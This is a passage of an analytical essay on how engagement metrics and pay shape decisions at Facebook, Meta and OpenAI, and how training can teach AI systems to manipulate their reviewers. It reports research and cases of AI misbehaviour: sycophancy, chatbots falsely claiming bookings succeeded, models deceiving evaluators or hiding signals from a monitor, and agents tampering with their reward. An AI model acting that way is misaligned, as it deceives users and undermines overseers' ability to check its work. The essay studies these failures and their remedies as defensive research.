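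Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the documents, thought this revenue explained why Facebook resisted even minor restraints, such as asking people whether they wanted to share a post with a large group. Fortune (2021) quoted her as saying, "They don't want 1% shorter sessions, because that's 1% less revenue." But Facebook did adopt some fixes that could reduce engagement. By September 2020, for example, it had cut the value of reaction emojis from five points to between zero and two, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

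Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. He said Facebook made the 2021 change because it now thought the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson told CNN that MSI was based on substantial research and was not a "sea change", since Facebook already counted likes, comments and shares.

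Stone's point fairly answers anyone who blames Facebook for political polarization, but Facebook could have played a small part in polarization and still have refused a useful fix to protect its numbers. The fall in time spent is a better defence, because the company expected it and went ahead anyway. But Zuckerberg testified that time spent had been a major goal until sometime in 2017, when the company began to focus on other measures (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). Facebook may have found it easier to accept the fall once it no longer judged its staff mainly by time spent.

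### How engagement reached reviews and pay

When senators asked Haugen in October 2021 why Facebook had kept downstream MSI, she said the company still tied employees' bonuses to it, Good Morning America reported. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, gave similar evidence in August 2026, when four US states took Facebook's parent company, Meta, to trial over harm to children. He said Meta rewarded employees using measures such as MSI and daily active users, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also said reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. Meta denied the states' allegations and argued that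 Béjar's opinions went beyond his work.

Haugen and Béjar agree that engagement affected pay, but neither is reported to have given a bonus formula or the amount of money at stake. Facebook had announced a change to its bonuses in early 2019. In *How Facebook is changing employee bonuses to focus on social progress*, Newton doubted that the change would matter much. A company-wide bonus for social progress can exist alongside engagement goals for individual teams, so an engineer could help Facebook meet its social goals and still get a poor review because her team's engagement numbers had fallen.

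George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, studied "Take a Break", a reminder that suggested a ten-minute pause after a long session. Teenagers had to turn it on themselves, and only about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up this kind of feature. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Volichenko told the jury that Meta, which owns Instagram, had rejected turning the reminder on by default because of the effect on core metrics. He said that a large fall in those metrics would have forced several levels of managers to explain it to their superiors.

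As at naviHealth, having to explain a bad number can discourage someone even if it doesn't affect her bonus. Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that the low take-up still amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and said that Meta's public statement about the tool had been accurate. Meta has since turned the reminder on by default for users under 18, so the numbers only delayed the change.

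Senior managers may have more at stake through shares than through bonuses. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in February 2026 that he earned about $900,000 a year, plus a bonus of up to half that amount and, in some years, stock worth more than $20 million (Munis, 2026, *Instagram boss reveals he’s paid $900K per year*). A 1 per cent fall in Meta's share price would take $200,000 off $20 million of stock, almost half his maximum bonus. Asked whether a ban on filters that alter people's faces might have hurt the business, he replied, "I was never worried about this affecting our stock price." His pay gave him a financial interest in the decision, but that doesn't prove the interest influenced it.

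The court never ruled on Béjar's or Volichenko's evidence. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The terms described by PPC Land (2026) include an independent auditor and a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, but nothing about staff goals or pay. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit. A team with an engagement goal would therefore have a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos, although Meta is not allowed to recommend them as a way round the limit once a teenager has reached it.

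### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

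OpenAI then checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

Testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

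The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of error because it relied on the same sort of approval as the training. If users give a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of frank answers and 80 per cent of flattering ones, training on those ratings makes flattery more common, and an A/B test will then show higher ratings. The test correctly measures what users like, but it can't show whether the training has made the answers worse. The expert testers judged the model against different standards, so they could notice a problem that the ratings missed.

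OpenAI's account describes a mistake of judgement more than a conflict of interest. The company's staff seem to have misread the evidence, whereas Marta understood the plumber's report but had a reason to ignore it. The account does not mention staff goals or pay, but blocking the launch may still have been hard to defend, because someone would have had to argue from a vague impression against a successful test. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

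In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The April update can't have caused those conversations, so withdrawing it may have removed only part of the problem.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company watches whether people return each day, week or month, though it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. Return visits are a form of engagement, and people may return because a chatbot flatters them as well as because it is useful. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October, and the company aimed to raise daily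 active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. ChatGPT's staff therefore had an engagement goal by then, whether or not it affected their pay.

### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that Altman restored it for paying subscribers within days. He said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. Futurism's *What Obsession?* describes the company as "totally blindsided" by users' attachment to the model. The restored version lacked the April update, but critics still considered GPT-4o unusually sycophantic.

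OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, chose it each day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had given newer models settings for warmth and enthusiasm after some users said they preferred GPT-4o's style. Many of the remaining GPT-4o users still objected to its retirement, and some tried to build copies of it.

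Once users are attached to a system, removing it can lower engagement by more than launching it raised engagement. Suppose a friendlier chatbot raises daily use by 3 per cent. A year later, people have come to rely on it, and removing it would reduce daily use by 5 per cent. The team then has more to lose by correcting the system than it gained by releasing it, and the potential loss may grow if the team waits for better evidence of harm.

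The history of GPT-4o fits this pattern. OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days and did not bring it back. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself in August, the model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. The company restored it within days and took another six months to retire it. But the two cases differ in other ways. The April withdrawal returned users to a version they already knew, while the August removal suddenly moved them to a new one. Some of those who complained may simply have thought GPT-4o wrote better or suited their work.

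By February 2026, OpenAI could probably afford to lose the model's daily users. If all 100,000 paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month, which is little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The loss could have been much larger in August, when nobody knew how many people would leave. Restoring the model for subscribers let OpenAI keep their payments while it found out.

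Users' attachment is also a legitimate reason for a company to be careful about removing a friendly chatbot, because doing so abruptly could harm the people the company was trying to protect. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with such a chatbot, and that others might grieve when they lost it.

To measure the effect of attachment, a company could give a friendlier version to randomly chosen new users, then withdraw it from some after a week and from others after six months. The six-month group would have to start earlier so that both groups switched to the same standard version on the same day. If more people in the six-month group cancelled than similar long-standing users who had never had the friendlier version, and the gap was smaller in the one-week group, attachment would probably be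 the cause.

### Changed users, changed numbers, changed decisions

The argument about engagement combines three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | Facebook | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed its users | Moderate for publishers and political parties, weak for ordinary users | Moderate for attachment, weak for lasting changes in behaviour |
| The system changed the team's numbers | Strong | Moderate |
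| The numbers changed the team's decisions | Strong for the 2020 refusal, moderate for Instagram's reminder | Strong for the April launch, moderate for the August reversal |

The Polish party's estimate is direct evidence that Facebook changed how some people posted, but parties may also blame the algorithm to excuse their attacks on opponents. Evidence about the public is harder to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite an analysis that found 43 per cent more insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The political conflict could explain much of that increase. Experiments on recommenders that shift users' preferences can test such effects more directly.

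A team's engagement numbers can rise even if its users don't change. For example, a ranking system that shows quarrelsome people more arguments will get more comments without making anyone more quarrelsome. The evidence from Facebook is stronger than the evidence from OpenAI because Facebook measured the effect on its numbers in its own tests, while OpenAI reported that users liked the April update but published no figures. Higher numbers are enough to affect the team's incentives, since the team would lose those gains by restraining the system, whether or not its users have changed.

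The third claim has good support because Stepanov's memo and OpenAI's account both report which numbers influenced a decision. But people can act on a number because they find it informative as well as because they are rewarded for improving it. OpenAI's staff may have launched the update because they believed good ratings were a sign of a better product. Evidence that pay was the reason is weak for Facebook and absent for ChatGPT, because no published record connects a particular refusal or launch to anyone's bonus.

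Meta could investigate this by using its own records to check whether, after the 2019 bonus change, it became more willing to adopt safety fixes that were expected to reduce engagement by the same amount. Public criticism was growing over the same period, so a rise in adoption would not be enough to show that bonuses mattered. A comparison between teams would be more convincing if the new bonus had changed some teams' pay much more than others'.

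## How training can teach influence over reviewers, and how to prevent it

Training can select for influence over reviewers even if nobody at the company would earn a bonus from it. Suppose the insurer trains its claims system on Marta's decisions, and the system receives more reward when she confirms a recommendation. On a simple claim, the system asks her to obtain two documents that nobody needs. The request irritates her, which lowers the system's reward on that file by 1. The request also puts her behind schedule, so she checks the next ten files less closely, and the system's reward on each of them rises by 0.3. Over the eleven files, the request increases the system's total reward by 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

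### When a pointless request pays

Training will tend to teach the system to make such requests if three conditions hold:

- The request changes the reviewer. Here, it leaves Marta with less time.
- The change raises later reward. Marta overrides fewer recommendations when she is in a hurry.
- The training algorithm credits that later reward to the request.

The first two conditions depend on the workplace and on what the reward measures. The third depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks.

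| Later files that count towards the request's reward | Total reward for the request |
|---|---|
| 0 (myopic training) | −1 |
| 3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | +0.2 |
| 10 | +2 |

Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor at each step instead of cutting them off sharply. With a factor of 0.9, the request is worth about 0.76. With any factor below about 0.79, the request loses more than it gains. For training to reinforce the request, the system also has to make it occasionally by chance.

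Myopic training does not prevent a system from learning to influence its reviewer when the benefit arrives on the same file. If the system attaches thirty pages of supporting material to a refusal and they discourage Marta from overriding it, the system gets its reward at once, and myopic training reinforces the padding.

### Learners that looked only one step ahead

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested the third condition in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. Marta's hurried decisions would be an example. Such changes can also be good, as when a collision warning makes crashes rarer. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they wanted to know what would reveal it.

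In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per turn, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting is better on any single turn, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation here represents the unwanted behaviour of accepting a worse result now to change the future.

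Simple myopic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate reward, but learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, cooperation often took over. A second test, in which a deliberately bad prediction made later predictions easier, produced the same kind of failure.

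A learner can also fail without an outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, a supposedly myopic learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. The algorithm therefore credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one. A claims system that often makes pointless requests could fail in the same way, because it would usually make them when Marta was already behind and confirming almost everything.

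Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, they changed interests more than ordinary recommenders did only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, so a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the experiment shows what an algorithm will exploit but not how easily real people's interests change.

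### Recommenders and chatbots that changed their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon training. The simulated users could drift towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, which made them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by users' engagement under their current tastes, then scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with and by those they would have developed with random recommendations.

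| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted training | Long-horizon training |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best on the usual measure because it had moved users towards tastes it could satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase the recommender's reward, and they warn that this may not be true in some real settings.

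Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them, even within one or two turns of conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One group of users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

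Another group of simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This meets all three conditions, since the advice changed what the users did, their choice raised later ratings, and training credited the advice for those ratings. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but argue that a chatbot could learn to encourage only people who are likely to enjoy the experience at first.

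"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes a chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users who wanted support for harmful habits. Only 2 per cent of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habits. It learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

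An AI system at work may be able to target individual reviewers because it may know more about them than a chatbot usually knows about a paid rater. A claims system that could see how often a reviewer agrees with it might learn that she rarely overrides anything near the end of the month. Training could then teach it to save its doubtful refusals for those days, even if the system never planned to influence her. Hiding reviewers' identities and targets from the system would make this harder and also guard against planned influence, but the system could still infer some of this information from the timing and style of reviewers' replies.

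The common remedies worked poorly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned instead to talk people out of travelling, which the filter missed more often.

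Williams and colleagues tried having the chatbots look up to ten steps ahead, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not rise significantly above the level with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe. It does show that a great deal of influence can develop without looking far ahead.

All of those users were simulated. The best evidence from real people is the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings helped a model convince hurried evaluators that wrong answers were correct. It is only indirect evidence about incentives, because the training did not change what those evaluators would gain or lose.

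### Experiments from 2026

AI evaluators have similar weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an AI evaluator answered questions about its work favourably. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the problems prevented the drop.

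An insurer could try something similar by having a specialist with no agreement target settle 1 per cent of the claims used for training. The share may need to be larger for human reviewers than it was for the AI evaluator. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which applies the economics of regulation to models that exploit their reward, also reports that frequent audits help.

A different approach is to tell the model during training how easily its evaluator gives in. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has a model judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem is right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point. Wrongly agreeing earns between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator is, which the model learns from a label. The deployer then always uses the label for a strict evaluator, in the hope that the model will stop flattering people.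 But this training may also teach the model when flattery earns more points. If it later infers from other clues that an evaluator is tired, it may flatter them despite the label.

Models can respond to such clues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluator modeling" for behaviour that depends on features of the evaluation, such as whether an output will be used for training. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers explicitly told models about their training.

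None of the experiments described here gave a model control over a reviewer's pay or queue length. A first test could use simulated reviewers with fixed working hours and a claims system that can request documents, which takes up the reviewers' time. Researchers would train one copy of the system with credit for the current file only and another with credit for the next ten files. If pointless requests became common only in the second copy, the experiment would show that training can select for adding to reviewers' workload. Researchers could then plant the same errors in both copies' output and have people review it to find out whether the requests made them miss more errors.

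### Approval in place of later results

One way to prevent this kind of influence is to remove the third condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results:

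reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. An overseer who thinks Marta doesn't need the two documents gives the request for them no approval, so the request's total stays at −1. If the documents would settle a doubtful claim, the overseer might give the request 2 points, for a total of 1, and the system would learn to ask for documents in such cases.

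The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control anything after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer, for example by making a request sound more useful than it is.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and part of its reward came from passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not written.

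In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

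MONA reduces performance because a system cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They considered MONA unnecessary for most systems in early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

The method also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion in the loan test with the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden code returned. An insurer could make the same mistake by approving requests that were associated with fewer overrides in past data. The forecast would then include the 3 points of later reward again, and the pointless request would again be worth 2.

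Good approval may be hard to obtain at the scale that training needs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a trained classifier as the overseer. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, but it could cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the data released with the original study, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the classifier.

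### Scoring an action the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to keep a system from benefiting when its action distorts the reviewer's score. The system picks two actions independently. It takes one, the reviewer scores the other, and training uses only that score.

Suppose a plain recommendation deserves 1 point and an unnecessary request deserves 0, but the request leaves Marta so rushed that she adds 5 points to whatever she scores next. In ordinary training, the request earns 5 points and the recommendation earns 1. Now suppose the scores are decoupled and the system makes the request half the time. Rushing Marta then raises the scores of both actions by 2.5 points on average. The recommendation averages 3.5 and the request 2.5, which preserves the 1-point difference they deserve.

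Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The gap between two blocks recorded the agent's score, so the agent could change the recorded score by moving the blocks. The table gives results for one of their two decoupled algorithms.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
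| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled myopic approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with a score the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval accounted for most of the improvement. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With the other algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The penalty backfired because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. A deployer that penalizes its system for obvious pressure on reviewers could similarly teach it to apply pressure that is harder to notice.

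The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if the distortion raises all scores equally. If Marta, when rushed, adds 5 points to plain recommendations but 8 to requests, perhaps because she approves long files without reading them, the averages become 3.5 and 4, and training favours the request. The method also needs accurate approval, which a trained network supplied in the experiment. Marta would have to judge recommendations that nobody used as well as the ones in her queue, which could worsen the overload the method is supposed to remedy.

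### Holding the reviewer constant

The second condition holds only if a changed reviewer raises the system's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes that link by calculating the reward as if the person had not changed. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to score and easy to manipulate, and it scores each action only on effects that do not pass through delicate parts.

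In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

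The insurer would estimate how Marta would have judged the next ten files with her usual amount of time, and reward the system according to that estimate. The ten gains of 0.3 would disappear, leaving the request worth −1.

The estimate is difficult because nobody observes how Marta would have judged those files, so the insurer needs a model of how requests, time and errors affect her decisions. The paper explains that experiments cannot settle such effects over several steps without further assumptions. Someone also has to decide which changes count as delicate. If Marta learns something from a well-written file and judges later ones better, holding her judgment constant would give the system no credit for the improvement.

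Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental harm either. The researchers applied their method to the news recommender from the 2020 study. The simulated users' interests drifted less, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But their interests still drifted, because the users grew more interested in anything they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Similarly, a faster claims system could exhaust Marta even though training gave it no reason to.

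### Penalties for changing people

Carroll and colleagues leave the incentive to influence users in place but offset it. They first train a model on records of past choices to predict how a new recommender would change users. They then train the recommender, giving it credit for engagement under users' current tastes and equal credit for what would have suited their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

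With this objective, the long-horizon recommender's score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' original tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by the randomly developed tastes. Engagement under current tastes fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a large commercial sacrifice, although 5.28 is only slightly below the 5.71 that short-sighted training produced without a penalty.

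The penalty only works if it is large enough. Suppose the pointless request delays Marta by fifteen minutes. A penalty of 0.1 per minute reduces the request's value from 2 to 0.5, so training still favours it. A penalty of 0.2 per minute reduces the value to −1, so training no longer favours it.

The penalty is better based on a drop in the share of planted errors Marta catches than on a drop in her override rate. If the system improves and makes half as many errors, she should override it less often, so a penalty on falling override rates would punish the improvement. The share of planted errors she catches should not fall just because the system has improved.

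A prediction model can also underestimate the harm. The three true scores of one recommender trained without a penalty totaled 3.36, but Carroll and colleagues' prediction model estimated the total at 7.17. That estimate was still lower than the one for the penalized version, so the model could help a company choose between the two. But a company that set a minimum acceptable score of 5 would have approved the harmful one.

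### Choosing between versions

A supplier can prevent influence during training and then reintroduce it when choosing which version to sell. Suppose it trains two versions myopically. By chance, one makes a pointless request every eleven files and the other never does. More myopic training would gradually remove the habit, but the supplier stops training and tests both versions for a month. The version with the habit earns 2 points more on every eleven files, so the supplier keeps that version. Its product team is doing what the outer-loop algorithm did in the 2020 experiments. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 GPT-4o update similarly measured users' approval.

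Choosing between versions shapes a model less than training does. Picking the best of eight versions provides at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, while a training run makes many small adjustments. But the effect can build up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next version. A supplier that chose a new version every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor ships its coding model, would make about 1,750 choices a year.

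Which version wins can depend on how the test assigns files. If each reviewer works with only one version, the version that makes requests gets all the later gains. If the supplier instead assigns each file to a version at random, both versions benefit from Marta's hurry. Each gains about 1.5 points over the next ten files, but the version that made the request lost a point by making it, so the other version wins.

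Krueger and colleagues tested a version of this idea called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the same environment. It reduced unwanted cooperation in the game to nearly normal levels in most cases, but did not work well for the news recommender. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the recommender experiment, swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, but later made the recommender more accurate, and interests then drifted further.

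Random assignment by file also doesn't help a supplier that moves every reviewer to the new version and then compares this month's override rate with last month's. Nor does it reveal harm to reviewers, which shows up only when some of them use one version for long enough to change. A supplier could therefore run two tests, assigning versions by file to choose between them and by reviewer to check whether reviewers still catch planted errors.

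Each of the four remedies needs an addition if it is to cover this stage as well.

| Remedy used in training | How version choice can undo it | What the supplier could add |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | The product test counts later results that training ignored | Have overseers judge each version's actions before seeing any results |
| Decoupled approval | Reviewers in the test score the actions that have affected them | Have people who have not used any of the versions score the same set of files |
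| Path-specific objective | The test counts gains from changed reviewers | Calculate the test score as if reviewers had not changed |
| Shift penalty | The test measures approval without the penalty | Subtract the same penalty from the test score |

The third addition has some experimental support, because Farquhar, Carey and Everitt changed the score that the outer loop used to choose between recommenders. The experiments described here did not test the others. Fresh reviewers would miss problems that appear only after months of use, and a version that writes persuasive summaries could still fool them.

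A supplier that did all this could still lose customers to one that didn't, if insurers buy whichever claims system has the fewest overrides. An insurer could instead compare the systems' accuracy on claims whose correct outcome it already knows.

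## Rules for paying, choosing and protecting reviewers

Better training would not change Marta's bonus, because her employer set it. The strongest test of changing this kind of arrangement comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where auditors' income depended on what they reported. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

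### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the pollution readings to the state regulator. Plants could therefore choose an auditor who would report what they wanted. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

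The researchers moved 233 randomly chosen plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Pay: a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Back-checks: engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later.
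- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
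|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to back-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some auditors still misreported readings. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of dust readings in a narrow band just below the limit, while back-checks found 19 per cent there. Under the new system, auditors reported 39 per cent in that band, while back-checks found 14 per cent.

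Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations hardest. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Comparing each firm's audits under the two systems gave similar results, so the new system changed how auditors behaved as well as which auditors did the work. Generous pay is unlikely to explain this, because the average fee rose by about $420, while an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have had to spend about $520 more to take them.

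Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid a fixed fee, and back-checks achieve little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win work. Non-randomized evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus brought a further improvement.

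False reports were common under the old system, even though its rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors. Limiting workloads or rotating staff may therefore not fix a deployer's reviews if pay and checking stay the same.

### What carries over to AI review

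Marta is like the auditors because her pay depends on what she reports. A reviewer with 15 seconds per item is like them too, because her employer pays for less time than a real check takes. The experiment is good evidence that people in this position change their behavior when someone else sets their pay and repeats some of their work.

The evidence from Gujarat is weaker on what an employer can achieve by itself, because the regulator there wanted accurate readings and gained nothing when a plant passed. An insurer saves money when Marta confirms a wrongful refusal, and a clinic earns more when Dr Novak signs an inflated note. A bonus fund that the insurer controls is therefore less independent than the one in Gujarat, and the insurer may prefer not to know what a second reader would find.

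Rechecking is also harder for the insurer than for the college, which can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers. Two careful reviewers may disagree about a flooded kitchen, so before penalizing Marta for differing from a second reviewer, the insurer would need to know how often two independent reviewers differ.

AI errors may be much rarer than violations in Gujarat, where back-checks found about 44 per cent of readings at old-system plants over the limit. If 1 per cent of Marta's 800 recommendations are wrong, rechecking a fifth of her files takes about 27 hours a month and covers, on average, only 1.6 of the eight errors, too few to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one.

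Sentinel tasks can fill this gap. With 40 planted errors a month, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent will find about 32, while one who catches half will find about 20. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer changes something at random to see whether the worker reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because pollution varied enough by itself.

The plants cleaned up because a bad report could lead to a penalty. An AI supplier has a comparable reason to reduce errors only if honest overrides can lead to a penalty too, for instance under a contract that requires it to refund part of its fee when audits find too many mistakes. Without such a penalty, better reviewing may correct individual claims but leave the system unchanged.

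### Targets and pay

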